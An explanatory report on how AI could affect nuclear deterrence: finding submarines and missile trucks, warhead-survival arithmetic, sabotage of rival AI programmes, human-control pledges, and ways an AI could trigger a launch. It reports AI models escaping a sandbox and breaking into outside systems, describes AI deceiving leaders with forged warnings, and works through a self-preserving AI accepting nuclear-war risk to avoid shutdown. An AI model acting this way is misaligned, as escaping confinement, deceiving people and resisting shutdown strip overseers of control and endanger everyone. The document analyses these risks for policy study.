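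Submarines are the hardest weapons to find. Seawater blocks radar, so navies rely mainly on sound, which the ocean distorts and mixes with the noise of shipping. Modern submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide. AI could combine data from thousands of sensors and search it for faint patterns. The sensors could include sonar, devices that detect a steel hull's effect on the Earth's magnetic field, and satellite radar that might pick up a submarine's wake.

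Winter-Levy doubts that this would make submarines easy to find. Watching even part of the oceans would take a huge number of underwater drones, most of which have little endurance and a short communication range. The defender could jam the sensors or play recordings of a submarine through underwater loudspeakers. Russia and China generally keep their missile submarines near home, where they are easier to protect. The attacker would also have to find every submarine at the same moment, because a single submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads, though navies usually load fewer.

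Submarines have been vulnerable before. From the 1960s to the 1980s, the US Navy was often able to track Soviet submarines, which were noisier than American ones and had to pass through the waters between Greenland, Iceland and Britain. But it never tracked them well enough to disarm the Soviet Union.

Missiles on trucks, which Russia and China both have, are a more promising target for AI. The United States probably collects more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can examine, and military parades provide plenty of pictures for training software to recognise the trucks. An attacker would not need to know a truck's exact position, because it could cover the surrounding area with nuclear explosions. The size of that area depends on how far the truck could have driven since someone last saw it:

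area = π × (speed × time)²

Suppose, for illustration, that a truck drives at 40 kilometres an hour and a warhead can wreck it from 3 kilometres away. If the truck was last seen 30 minutes before the explosion, it could be anywhere within 20 kilometres of that spot, and the attacker would need at least 45 warheads to cover the area. If AI cut the delay to six minutes, the minimum would fall to two. A truck that had to stay on roads would have fewer places to go. But a missile from another continent takes about half an hour to arrive, so the attacker could use a fresher sighting only if it had missiles nearby or could redirect them in flight.

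The defender can respond cheaply. Doubling the truck's speed would quadruple the area it could reach, raising the minimum number of warheads needed after a 30-minute delay to 178. Nets over roads and dummy trucks would also make the search harder. James Fearon, a political scientist at Stanford, notes in Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) that no AI can predict a coin toss made in private, so commanders could choose their moves at random. AI can also help the defender hide. *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare*, a 2026 RAND report by Burdette and colleagues, recommends that American forces use AI for deception.

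Bombers on open airfields are much easier to hit. In June 2025 Ukrainian drones damaged more than 40 Russian strategic bombers, according to the Global Challenges Foundation's *Multi-domain escalation risk*, though American officials estimated about 20. Wilfred Wan of SIPRI, who wrote the chapter, thinks Russia might have reacted far more violently if it had seen the raid as a deliberate Western attempt to weaken its nuclear forces. The raid left Russia's submarines and land-based missiles untouched, but it showed that a state without nuclear weapons could damage another state's nuclear arsenal.

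### Missile defence and command networks

Even an imperfect missile shield could make a first strike more tempting, because it would only have to cope with the enemy missiles that survived the strike rather than the whole arsenal. AI could help by predicting a missile's path and distinguishing real warheads from decoys.

The defender would still have the harder job. Decoys are usually much cheaper than interceptors, and submarines can attack from unexpected directions. Software that identifies decoys would need examples to learn from, but a rival could hide its decoys or stage misleading missile tests. Winter-Levy puts the cost of a proposed American system at about $3.5 trillion over 20 years, and says it might stop North Korea's missiles but not an arsenal the size of Russia's. Even a perfect missile shield would not stop bombs delivered in other ways. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered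 torpedo with a very long range, and Fearon thinks states could smuggle small nuclear devices into an enemy's country.

Cyberattacks on the command network are harder to assess, because states keep both their weaknesses and their defences secret. An attack might delay retaliation long enough for the attacker's missiles to reach their targets. But the attacker could not test its software on the real network without risking discovery, and some forces are prepared to retaliate after losing contact with their leaders. British submarines, for example, carry a sealed letter from the prime minister with instructions for the commander if a nuclear attack has destroyed the country.

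### How many warheads would survive

If a state has 200 warheads and an attacker can destroy each one with probability p, an average of 200 × (1 − p) warheads will survive. If each attempt succeeds or fails independently, the chance that none survives is p²⁰⁰.

| Chance of destroying each warhead | Average number of survivors | Chance that none survives |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 20 | less than 1 in a billion |
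| 99% | 2 | 13% |
| 99.9% | 0.2 | 82% |

Even with a 99.9 per cent chance of destroying each warhead, the attacker has nearly a one in five chance of facing retaliation. To be 99 per cent sure of destroying them all, it would need a success rate of about 99.995 per cent against each one.

Missile defence would help the attacker less than one might expect. If the attacker destroyed 90 per cent of 200 warheads and its defences stopped 80 per cent of the rest, an average of four would still get through. The chance that none did would be under 2 per cent.

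The attempts would not be independent, though. Warheads on the same submarine survive or sink together, and one piece of software might track every target. The next table keeps the success rate at 99 per cent but changes how failures are connected.

| What the attack depends on | Average number of survivors | Chance that none survives | Average number if any survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 separate attempts | 2 | 13% | 2.3 |
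| Sinking 10 submarines with 20 warheads each | 2 | 90% | 21 |
| One system that finds all the warheads or none | 2 | 99% | 200 |

When failures are connected, an attack is much more likely to succeed completely, but the consequences are much worse if it doesn't. In the last row, the attacker has a 99 per cent chance of escaping retaliation and a 1 per cent chance of facing the entire arsenal.

An attacker could also overlook the chance that its attempts to destroy warheads would fail together. Suppose its software has tracked 99.9 per cent of targets in peacetime, but there is a 5 per cent chance that the defender has a secret countermeasure that would save half of its warheads. The average number of survivors then rises from 0.2 to 5.2. Years of peacetime tracking would help to confirm the 99.9 per cent figure but reveal little about the countermeasure, because the defender would hold it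 back for a war. Fearon similarly doubts that even a very advanced AI could reliably estimate the whole attack's chance of success, because the attack would depend on thousands of uncertain steps that nobody could rehearse under real conditions.

Whether a partly successful strike would be worth attempting is a political question. Many academics think that if even a tenth of Russia's or China's weapons got through, the result would be so devastating that destroying the rest would hardly matter. American policy has long favoured "damage limitation", which treats losing two cities as very different from losing twenty. Under that policy, AI that raised the share of weapons destroyed from 80 to 90 per cent would be valuable, because it would halve the number left. It would also give the other side more reason to worry, even though a complete disarming strike remained almost impossible.

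Small arsenals are the most exposed. If each attempt to destroy a warhead had a 99 per cent chance of success, independent of the others, an attacker would have a 55 per cent chance of destroying all of North Korea's estimated 60 warheads, but a 0.2 per cent chance of destroying all of China's 620. These figures assume the attacker could find the warheads.

Rapid progress in AI could also tempt a state to strike first. Pimpale (2026) argues in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* that a large lead in AI could upset the nuclear balance, and that a successful first strike could start and end a war in hours. Winter-Levy and Lalwani accept that rapid advances could open temporary "windows of vulnerability", when one side improves its methods of attack faster than the other can adapt. Rivals might not notice software that got more out of intelligence a state already collected,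 though they would notice a network of sensors spreading across an ocean. But armed forces need time to test and adopt new technology, and a president would have to trust the system enough to risk the country on it. Even a large advantage does not always lead to an attack, as when the United States did not attack the Soviet Union during the four years when only it had nuclear weapons.

AI might find methods of attack that nobody has thought of yet. Fearon argues that if AI may do anything the laws of physics allow, the debate becomes pointless, because someone can always imagine a way around any defence. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, reply that trying to foresee what a superintelligence could do might be like gorillas trying to foresee how humans could defeat them. Their comparison is a good reason not to treat today's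 limits as permanent, but it gives a government no basis for believing that a particular attack would work.

### How fear alone raises the danger

A state that wrongly believes its weapons are vulnerable may still prepare to fire them on warning. Suppose that a leader regards starting a nuclear war by mistake as exactly as bad as losing the ability to retaliate against a real attack. Let q be the chance that an alarm is real, and v the chance, in the leader's opinion, that an attack would destroy the country's ability to retaliate. Launching then seems better than waiting if:

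q × v > 1 − q, which means q > 1 / (1 + v)

A leader who thinks v is 5 per cent would launch only if the alarm were more than 95 per cent likely to be real. The threshold drops to 67 per cent if v is 50 per cent, and to 53 per cent if v is 90 per cent. Most leaders would probably consider a mistaken nuclear war much worse than losing the ability to retaliate, so their thresholds would be higher than these, but a higher v would still lower them.

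In the earlier example of two sensors that shared some of their faults, a double alarm during a crisis had a 91 per cent chance of being real. Given the same alarm, a leader who trusted the country's submarines to survive would wait, but one who believed the rival's technology gave it an even chance of destroying them would launch. One time in eleven, the alarm would be false and that launch would start a nuclear war by mistake.

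Each side's fear can also increase the other's. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) argues that as nuclear powers come to fear losing their weapons, they move closer to hair-trigger alert and have to take more ambiguous signs of attack seriously. Their rivals may see these preparations as a sign of attack. Fearon thinks that mutual fear in a severe crisis is a more likely cause of war than a planned attack by a government confident of success. His doubts about disarming strikes are therefore only partly reassuring, because leaders would have to share them.

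A state that fears losing its arsenal to a first strike could build more weapons. If an attacker had a 99 per cent chance of destroying each warhead, expanding from 200 to 400 warheads would cut the chance of losing them all from 13 per cent to under 2 per cent. But its rival would then have more weapons to fear, and might expand in turn. This is harder to stabilise with three major nuclear powers, because an arsenal large enough to deter two rivals can look excessive to each of them. New technology has driven arms racing before. American missile defence plans, and the United States' withdrawal from a treaty that limited such defences, appear to have encouraged Russia to develop Poseidon.

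Some of the other precautions are also dangerous. Missile trucks that drive faster are more likely to crash. Submarines that communicate less often are harder to find, but harder to reach with an order to stop. Giving junior officers authority to launch makes it harder for an enemy to prevent retaliation, but easier for someone to launch by mistake. Larger arsenals could also make a war deadlier by putting more soot into the atmosphere.

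### Attacking a rival's AI programme

A preventive attack on an AI programme would probably target data centres or chip factories rather than nuclear weapons. The attacker would fear a rival building artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match people at most intellectual tasks, or superintelligence, which would far surpass them. The attacker might expect the first country with such a system to gain so much military and economic power that others could never catch up.

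In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, proposed using this fear to keep the peace. They called this mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025) describes it as the AI counterpart of mutually assured destruction. Under MAIM, if one state tried to dominate the world through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project. Each state would know this in advance, so none would expect to gain by trying.

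*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes how sabotage could escalate. A state might begin with cyberattacks or secretly corrupt a rival's AI models, and in extreme cases destroy data centres or the supply of chips. States have often sabotaged one another's military projects. The Stuxnet computer worm damaged Iranian equipment for enriching uranium, and Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981. Iran and Iraq had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, but the two leading AI powers, the United States and China, both have them.

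MAIM could be less stable than nuclear deterrence. A nuclear attack is unmistakable once warheads explode, but outsiders cannot easily tell when an AI project has become a bid for dominance. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI capabilities cannot be counted the way missiles can, and that existing tests of them are imprecise. A state could therefore attack an ordinary commercial project, or wait until it was too late to stop a dangerous one. Cyberattacks might not do enough damage, and the victim could rebuild in secret. The threat of sabotage might also encourage a state to hide its project and finish it faster.

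Sabotage could also lead to nuclear war. A state whose data centres were attacked might see this as the start of a larger campaign, particularly if the centres also served its armed forces. Wan notes that some nuclear-armed states have changed their official policies to allow nuclear retaliation for serious non-nuclear attacks.

Several critics of MAIM would rather make attacks less useful than threaten them. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay in a newsletter on the geopolitics of AGI, proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience. RAND's 2026 "AGI Rideout" strategy would make the American AI industry harder to disrupt and prepare to counter rivals' new military uses of AI. A country that could withstand a rival's breakthrough would have less reason to attack to prevent one. But the same measures would make it harder to stop a project that really was dangerous,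 as MAIM is meant to do.

### How likely is a preventive war?

A preventive attack makes sense only if it reduces one danger by more than it increases another. Suppose a leader believes there is a 20 per cent chance that a rival's AI will let it dominate the world, and that bombing the rival's data centres would halve that chance. If the leader considers such domination half as bad as nuclear war, the attack would be worthwhile only if its chance of causing a nuclear war were below 5 per cent. Few leaders could be that confident that bombing China or the United States would not start a nuclear war.

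RAND's *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash, 2025) reached a broadly similar conclusion. It examined three ways the race could lead to preventive war and found the probability low in absolute terms. It found such a war more likely if a state that already had AGI wanted to keep others from getting it than if a state wanted to stop a rival from getting it first. One possible reason is that a state with AGI might feel strong enough to attack, while a state without it would be attacking from a weaker position. As a counterexample, the United States did not go to war to preserve its nuclear monopoly in the 1940s.

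Whether a state strikes first depends heavily on what its leaders believe about AI. According to the newsletter Import AI, the RAND research presents a dilemma, because telling politicians how powerful AI could become might help them to prepare but might also make them more willing to go to war over it. Rendall and colleagues suggest that many leaders will dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, which makes a preventive war less likely but also makes them slower to deal with AI's other dangers. They think attitudes could change quickly if a rival's AI were visibly improving itself at great speed. The United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962, and a leader might take a similar risk to avoid permanent domination.

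The case for a preventive attack also depends partly on whether AI can defeat nuclear deterrence. If a country could still destroy its enemy's cities after the enemy had built AGI, it would have much less to fear from losing the race. Fearon gives the example of North Korea, whose economy is tiny beside those of the United States and South Korea but whose nuclear weapons protect it from invasion. He concludes that neither a frantic arms race nor a preventive attack is justified. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, is more worried. In the same Perry World House collection, he points out that the Cold War powers had years to develop rules and habits for avoiding war, whereas AI could change the military situation in weeks or months. A leader who thought a rival was about to neutralise their own country's nuclear weapons might strike on incomplete information.

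There is more evidence that governments see AI as a race than that they would start a war over it. In 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended developing AGI through a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. In September 2026 the New York Times quoted Donald Trump as saying, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Rendall and colleagues cite both as signs of a dangerous race, but neither is a threat to attack anyone. They add that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence.

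RAND's *Infinite Potential* exercise gives some idea of how American officials might respond to a more immediate threat. In its scenario, China approved a $200 billion programme to achieve AGI within 12 months, and then an American company claimed to have achieved it. The published summary emphasises participants' interest in understanding AI developments at home and abroad and in building closer ties between the government and AI companies. That is mildly reassuring, but the participants faced no real danger, and the exercise cannot show what Chinese leaders would do if the United States seemed about to win the race to AGI.

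Taiwan could link the two rivalries, because it makes a large share of the world's advanced chips and China claims the island as its own. A conflict there would threaten both the supply of chips for AI and the balance of power in Asia. If leaders believed that the winner would control the future of AI, they might take greater risks over Taiwan. The AI race could then contribute to a nuclear war even if no leader had decided to fight one over AI.

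## Whether an AI system could start a nuclear war without a human order

An AI system could start a nuclear war without a genuine human order in three ways. A state could give it the power to launch, it could break into the systems that launch weapons, or it could deceive people into launching them. RAND's 2025 study of extinction divided the possibilities in much the same way, according to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025). With today's technology, deception is the most plausible, because the people launching the weapons would already have the authority and codes to do so.

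ABC News' *A look at AI doomsday scenarios* (2026) reports that RAND's researchers concluded AI could not "at present" cause the use of nuclear weapons, because command and control has strict safeguards. The researchers added that this could change if AI became part of the chain of decisions or gained unauthorised access. The safeguards protect well against intruders but do much less to keep a leader from believing something false.

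### A state lets a machine launch

For an AI system to start a nuclear war without a human order, a government would have to connect it to its nuclear weapons, give it any codes that crews now need, and leave it running without requiring a person to approve a launch. A single error would then be enough to start a war, even if the system were neither hostile nor very capable.

If a state chose to let an AI system launch nuclear weapons, technical safeguards would offer little protection, since the state would have removed them itself. The strongest barrier is that leaders do not want to give up the decision. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) argues that no elected leader would hand over the most important decision of their life, and that authoritarian leaders are even less willing to share power with anyone or anything. It cites a study of more than 9,000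 AI-related requests for proposals from the Chinese armed forces, none of which concerned nuclear decisions. States also have less to gain from AI in nuclear war than in conventional war, where it helps forces find and hit thousands of moving targets, because nuclear planners mostly choose large targets in advance.

This is convincing for a leader who feels secure, but one who expects to die in the first minutes of a war might delegate the launch to ensure retaliation. The Soviet Union partly automated retaliation with Perimeter, though an officer still had to take the last step. North Korea's 2022 law on nuclear forces calls for a strike "automatically and immediately" if an attack endangers the command system. Outsiders do not know whether that means a machine or officers with standing orders. In *Self-Sovereign AI and Catalytic Nuclear War*, Panda (2026) gives a badly built North Korean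 system of automatic retaliation as an example of how a state could lose control of its own weapons. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) argue in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* that AI could make nuclear threats more effective, which might give states another reason to automate. The Chinese documents are reassuring but limited evidence, because a government that wanted such a system would be unlikely to advertise for one.

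### An AI system breaks in

To cause a launch, an intruder would have to enter a closed military network and then either forge an order that crews accepted or make the equipment launch without them. RAND expected an advanced AI to reach nuclear systems through computer connections rather than physical access. The most valuable barriers are therefore those that software cannot cross alone.

| Barrier | What it does | Main weakness |
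|---|---|---|
| Isolated networks | Keep launch equipment off the internet | People still bring in software and spare parts |
| Codes | Let crews reject a forged order, and lock many weapons | No help if a deceived leader supplies the right code |
| Two-person rules | Stop one crew member from launching alone | Both people may believe the same false order |
| Physical custody | Keeps warheads under guard, sometimes apart from their missiles | Much weaker for missiles ready to fire |
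| Independent confirmation | Compares a warning with other sensors and sources | Fails if one intruder or fault affects all the sources |

Physical custody is the strongest barrier where a state stores its warheads apart from their launchers, as China does with most of its force. Someone has to move and mount the warhead, which no computer program can do. Custody offers much less protection for warheads on high alert, so codes and two-person rules matter most for those. In the American missile fields, two officers have to turn their keys together, and normally a crew in a separate bunker has to do the same. British submarine crews need no code from London to fire, so Britain relies more heavily on several people on board acting together.

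Isolating a system from the internet helps protect it, but the Stuxnet worm reached Iranian equipment that had no internet connection. Isolated systems can also fail without being attacked. In October 2010 a hardware fault cut American officers in Wyoming off from 50 nuclear missiles for most of an hour. None launched, because a launch needs a precise series of correct commands, which a fault is very unlikely to produce. Disabling a system like this is much easier than making it fire, but it could still be dangerous in a crisis, since officers who lost contact with their missiles might think an enemy had begun an attack.

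Outsiders cannot test any of these barriers. Confidence in them rests on what governments have published about their design and on 80 years without a reported unauthorised launch, though in almost all of those years no AI system could have attempted one.

### The breaches of 2026

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI revealed that two of its models had escaped from a test and hacked into Hugging Face, an online library of AI models. Klare writes that the company had combined GPT-5.6 Sol with a more powerful unreleased model and used them for complex cyberattacks to find weaknesses in highly secure systems. The models should have stayed inside a sandbox, a closed digital environment, but they created agents, programs that can carry out several tasks on their own, and got out. Anthropic has disclosed that its systems broke into computers at three organisations.

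People disagree about what these incidents mean. Klare treats the Hugging Face case as a sign that AI is likely to pursue interests of its own. Biddle (2026), in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, compares the tests to a guided missile that veers off course after people have fired it, and is sceptical of talk about bad intentions. Biddle's reading needs fewer assumptions, because OpenAI had given the models the job of attacking computers. But the disagreement matters little for the security of a nuclear network, because an agent that enters the wrong network by persisting at its task can do as much harm there as one pursuing its own interests.

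The incidents show that agents can breach ordinary networked systems that nobody told them to attack. They also show that a closed environment may be less closed than its engineers believe, which is more relevant to nuclear forces because they also rely on isolation. However, a sandbox usually isolates programs using other software, while launch equipment is physically separate and operated by crews with codes and keys. None of the disclosed breaches involved a nuclear weapon system or required an agent to get past people following a launch procedure. The incidents also don't show how often an agent given an ordinary office task would do something similar.

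The 2026 International AI Safety Report, which Axios cites, judged that current systems could not cause humanity to lose control. AI would first have to become much better at planning over long periods, hiding what it does, evading oversight, gaining access to real-world systems and resisting shutdown. The Hugging Face incident is evidence of some progress in gaining access and escaping confinement, but it provides less evidence about long-term planning.

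Breaches are a more immediate concern for the systems around nuclear command, such as intelligence databases and the sensors that conventional forces use. The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* urges leaders to examine the use of AI in all of these systems, because it may give leaders false confidence in the information they receive. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (2026) warns that states are already adding AI to nuclear systems without the safety and security frameworks they need to manage the consequences. It recommends that every nuclear-armed state review its safeguards again, taking AI into account.

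### An AI system deceives people into launching

A deception could cause a launch only if false information reached someone who can order one, that person believed it strongly enough to act, and nobody with better information intervened in time. RAND distinguished "soft" disinformation, such as messages that persuade leaders a strike is necessary, from "hard" disinformation, such as manipulated technical data.

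Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, warned in an interview with the news agency AFP that an out-of-control AI could "convince people to initiate nuclear war", including by hacking into early-warning systems (Geo News, *Doomsday tech*, 2026). He said such existential fears concern future AI rather than current systems. He considers human misuse of AI a greater risk for the next year or two.

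If an AI system used a false warning to trick the president into ordering a launch, codes and two-person rules would help it, because they exist to prove that an order comes from the president, and this one would. The strongest barrier is independent confirmation of the warning before the president decides.

Forgery weakens that barrier, and the earlier example of the two sensors shows by how much. In a crisis where one suspicious event in 1,000 is a real attack, an alarm from two independent sensors is 99.9 per cent likely to be real. Suppose that an intruder can also make both sensors show an attack in one out of every 1,000 harmless events. A million events would then produce about 1,000 genuine double alarms and about 1,000 false ones, nearly all of them forged:

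P(attack given a double alarm) ≈ 1,000 / (1,000 + 1,000) = 50%

Officers who did not know about the intruder would still believe the 99.9 per cent figure. A third sensor would help only if the intruder could not reach it. A nuclear explosion is the hardest evidence to forge, so waiting for one is by far the best protection against a false warning, and a leader who launches on warning gives up that protection.

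### False reports in real crises

The closest known case to this kind of deception came in the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran. According to *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026), an intelligence report that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme circulated across the US military and caused alarm. Biddle writes that an analyst at Special Operations Command had used a language model to generate the report. American forces prepared to intercept the ship. *US Military Nearly Intercepted Chinese Ship After AI-Generated Intelligence Error* (Mehta, 2026) reports that officials found the mistake shortly before the planned operation.

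Some details are uncertain. CNN, which broke the story, relied on four anonymous sources. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) says that the report was prepared with the help of AI and that the analyst had misidentified the cargo, so it is unclear how much of the error came from the model. Biddle thinks the incident could have led to human extinction, but that goes too far. Boarding a ship is a conventional operation, and both governments would have had to escalate several times before anyone used a nuclear weapon. Even then, a nuclear war would probably leave survivors.

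The case still matters because a false report passed from one analyst to an armed force preparing for action against a nuclear-armed state, and no reports suggest that anyone meant to deceive. An AI system that tried to mislead people could presumably get a false report at least as far. People caught this error because they had time to check it, but a missile warning would give them only minutes.

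Forged media has also reached leaders. AI Frontiers notes that American and Pakistani leaders have reacted to AI-generated images and promoted them online. During the May 2025 fighting between India and Pakistan, a forged video appeared to show a Pakistani general admitting the loss of two aircraft, and some Indian news outlets repeated it. Days after the ceasefire, Pakistan's foreign minister told the Senate that a British newspaper had called the country's air force the undisputed king of the skies. The Pakistani newspaper Dawn found that the front page he quoted was fake. Neither forgery is known to have affected nuclear forces, and a flattering newspaper page is very different from a false order to attack, but both spread during a conflict between two nuclear-armed states, and one misled a senior minister.

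Leaders have fallen for false stories even without AI. In 2016 Pakistan's defence minister read a fabricated news article about an Israeli nuclear threat and publicly reminded Israel that Pakistan was a nuclear state too. AI makes false stories more numerous and more realistic. GovCon Wire's *Iran & US Adversaries Using AI-Generated Misinformation to Distort Conflicts* reports that Iran has used AI-generated content to spread false stories, with help from Russia and China, and that such content can impair the decisions of even experienced military planners. Slovic and Lin (2026), in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, warn that the sheer quantity of information could overwhelm leaders in a crisis and worsen their existing blind spots.

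A leader is unlikely to order a launch because of a forged video, but forged media could make an attack seem more likely before any alarm sounds. In the earlier sensor example, a single alarm had a 50 per cent chance of being real in a crisis and a 0.1 per cent chance in peacetime. After a run of convincing forgeries, a leader could treat a peacetime alarm as if it had come in a crisis, although the true danger had not changed. An ordinary false alarm might then be enough to prompt a launch order.

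A leader who knows that voices and videos are easy to fake may also ignore a genuine assurance from the other side that it is not attacking. Governments can reduce this problem by using secure direct lines, where messages are much harder to forge than on social media. Panda warns, though, that an AI agent might get into poorly protected communications during a crisis and send false messages from one state to the other.

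### Vermeer's four requirements

Starting a nuclear war and killing everyone are very different tasks. Writing in Scientific American, Michael Vermeer lists four things an AI system would need in order to cause extinction:

- an objective to cause extinction
- control of the physical means of killing, for example missile launch systems or chemical plants
- the ability to persuade people to help it, and to hide what it is doing for long enough
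- the ability to keep going without people, because it would have to hunt down survivors after society had collapsed

He and his colleagues concluded that an AI system would fail unless it had all four, and that none of their extinction scenarios could happen by accident. But he thinks it plausible that someone could create a system with all four, perhaps unintentionally.

A system could start a nuclear war with far less.

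| Requirement for extinction | Needed if a state delegates launch? | Needed to break in? | Needed to deceive people? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective to cause extinction | No | No | No |
| Control of physical systems | The state provides it | Yes | No, because people launch the weapons |
| Persuading people and hiding its actions | No | Mainly hiding | Yes |
| Operating without people | No | No | No |

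Vermeer's list is therefore a reason to doubt that AI could cause extinction with nuclear weapons, but it gives little reassurance about the risk of nuclear war itself. RAND saw "no plausible way for AI to overcome existing constraints to cause extinction" partly because it thought a single nuclear winter would leave survivors. It also considered combinations, such as nuclear attacks on survivors of an engineered disease, which would make extinction more likely than either method alone.

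A common objection to this approach is that a system able to meet all four requirements would not need nuclear weapons. It could already run power stations and factories by itself and get people to serve its goals. People who seize power rarely have to kill everyone in their way. The Netherlands, a country of nine million people, surrendered in 1940 after German bombs killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam. On this view, the decisive event is the loss of control, after which the system could cause extinction by other means and at any speed. Rotterdam is an imperfect comparison, because a German army had already overrun much of the country, and an AI system would need some equivalent of that army. But the objection exposes a limit of RAND's method, which was to examine whether AI could kill everyone through nuclear war, disease or a heated climate.

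The more capable an AI system is, the less it needs nuclear weapons, which also weakens the claim that AI threatens humanity mainly through them. Nuclear weapons matter most for systems that are too limited to take control of anything but could still cause or exploit a mistake.

### Whether an AI system would have a reason

Today's AI runs in data centres that depend on people for electricity, cooling and a steady supply of new parts. A large nuclear war would destroy many of the cities and factories that provide these. RAND's researchers made a similar point about an engineered pandemic, arguing that once enough people had died, the infrastructure AI depends on would almost certainly shut down. An AI system with the goal of staying in operation would therefore have a strong reason to prevent a nuclear war, at least until robots could maintain its equipment.

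Such a system might still have reason to provoke a crisis. Strategists call a war between two nuclear-armed states "catalytic" when a third party deliberately sets it off, usually because it expects to benefit. They have mostly considered smaller states or terrorist groups as the third party, but Panda suggests that it could be a "self-sovereign" AI, one that earns enough money to pay for its own computing and is therefore hard to shut down. It would not need access to a nuclear system. It might, for example, pose online as a trusted independent analyst and publish false evidence about one side's missiles. A confrontation between two rival governments could be useful to it if they were about to regulate the computers it ran on.

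A simple calculation shows how this could go wrong. Suppose the system faces a 30 per cent chance that the two governments will shut it down, and a crisis between them would cut that to 15 per cent. Let p be the chance that the crisis leads to a nuclear war that destroys the system. It is more likely to survive by causing the crisis if:

(1 − p) × 0.85 > 0.70, which means p < 0.176

A system that cared only about its own survival would thus accept a risk of nuclear war of up to about 17 per cent. The figures are invented, but the result does not depend much on them. Reliance on human industry gives an AI system a reason to avoid nuclear war, but not every risk of one.

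Panda offers this as a possibility that deserves study, and does not suggest that a self-sovereign AI exists yet. He expects that agents whose goals fit human interests reasonably well would not set out to cause a nuclear war. He worries more about side effects of ordinary-looking goals, such as acquiring more computing power or competing with other agents. Even after people discovered such an agent, a frightened government might suspect that its enemy controlled the agent.

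The argument from self-interest also depends on the system valuing its own survival. A model completing a task may give no weight to what happens to it afterwards, and a faulty warning program has no interests at all. A state or armed group that hoped to gain from a war between two others could also use AI to forge evidence to provoke one, and the system would need no motive of its own to do as its users asked.

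## Promises to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons

Governments can block the most direct way for AI to start a nuclear war by never giving it the power to launch nuclear weapons. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all except Israel and North Korea, have said in some form that people should keep control of nuclear weapons or of decisions to use them. Some of these statements cover much more than others.

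### What each state has said

The table draws mainly on the Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, last reviewed in July 2026.

| State | Date | Statement | Form and legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, United Kingdom, France | August 2022 | "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use | Joint working paper, not binding |
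| United States, China | November 2024 | "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" | Statement by Joe Biden and Xi Jinping, not binding |
| United States | 2024 | AI should not compromise "positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President" on nuclear use | Section 1638 of the defence act for 2025, American law |
| United States | May 2026 | A person will always be "in the loop", both when the president is being advised on nuclear use and when crews carry out the order | National report, not binding |
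| United Kingdom | June 2022 | "human political control of our nuclear weapons is maintained at all times" | Defence AI strategy, not binding |
| China | November 2025 | People take "ultimate responsibility", with all relevant weapons under human control | White paper, not binding |
| India | February 2026 | "decisions regarding nuclear weapons will remain under human control" | Speech by the foreign secretary, not binding |
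| Russia | 2026 | "human involvement and judgment play a decisive role" in nuclear matters | National report, not binding |
| Pakistan | After a UN resolution of December 2024 | It supports human control over decisions on nuclear use and urges nuclear-weapon states to endorse it | Written reply to the UN, not binding |
| Israel, North Korea | – | None | – |

Only the American statute has the force of law. It covers the execution of the president's decision, but not the earlier warning or choice of options. It also states a policy without prohibiting the armed forces from building any specific system, and a later Congress could repeal it. A government can drop any of the other promises without breaking a treaty, though the Trump administration repeated the American promise in 2026.

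In its reply, Pakistan supports the principle but does not quite say how it runs its own forces. In 2024, however, Pakistan joined the United States, Britain and France in endorsing a summit document on military AI that used almost the same words as those three countries' 2022 paper. Russia opposes putting terms such as "meaningful human control" into international agreements because they have no clear legal definition. The terms do lack one, though this position also suits Russia because it prefers to regulate itself.

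AI Frontiers argues that Biden and Xi readily agreed to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons because neither would ever have let AI decide on a launch. If so, their promise is easy to believe but changes little. ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, a discussion with two former American officials, treats the agreement as only a starting point. A promise would matter more from a government that feared losing its leaders in a first strike. North Korea has made no such promise, and its law calls for an automatic strike if an attack endangers its command system.

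### The UN resolution of 2025

The UN General Assembly first took up AI in nuclear command on 1 December 2025. In *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), it demanded that states maintain human control and oversight over their nuclear command systems. It also urged nuclear-armed states to publish policies saying that systems with AI will not "autonomously initiate decisions" on nuclear use. The resolution, which is not legally binding, passed by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions.

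No nuclear-armed state voted for the resolution. The United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea voted against it, while China, India and Pakistan abstained. Mennesson and Harjani (2026) summarise the reasons several of them gave in *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus*. Russia thought the nuclear-weapon states should discuss the subject among themselves before the Assembly did. The United States, Britain and France objected that the text did not reflect AI's potential benefits for nuclear command, and China's reasoning was similar. Pakistan complained that the text left out risks beyond command systems and overlooked differences in how states manage those systems and what they disclose.

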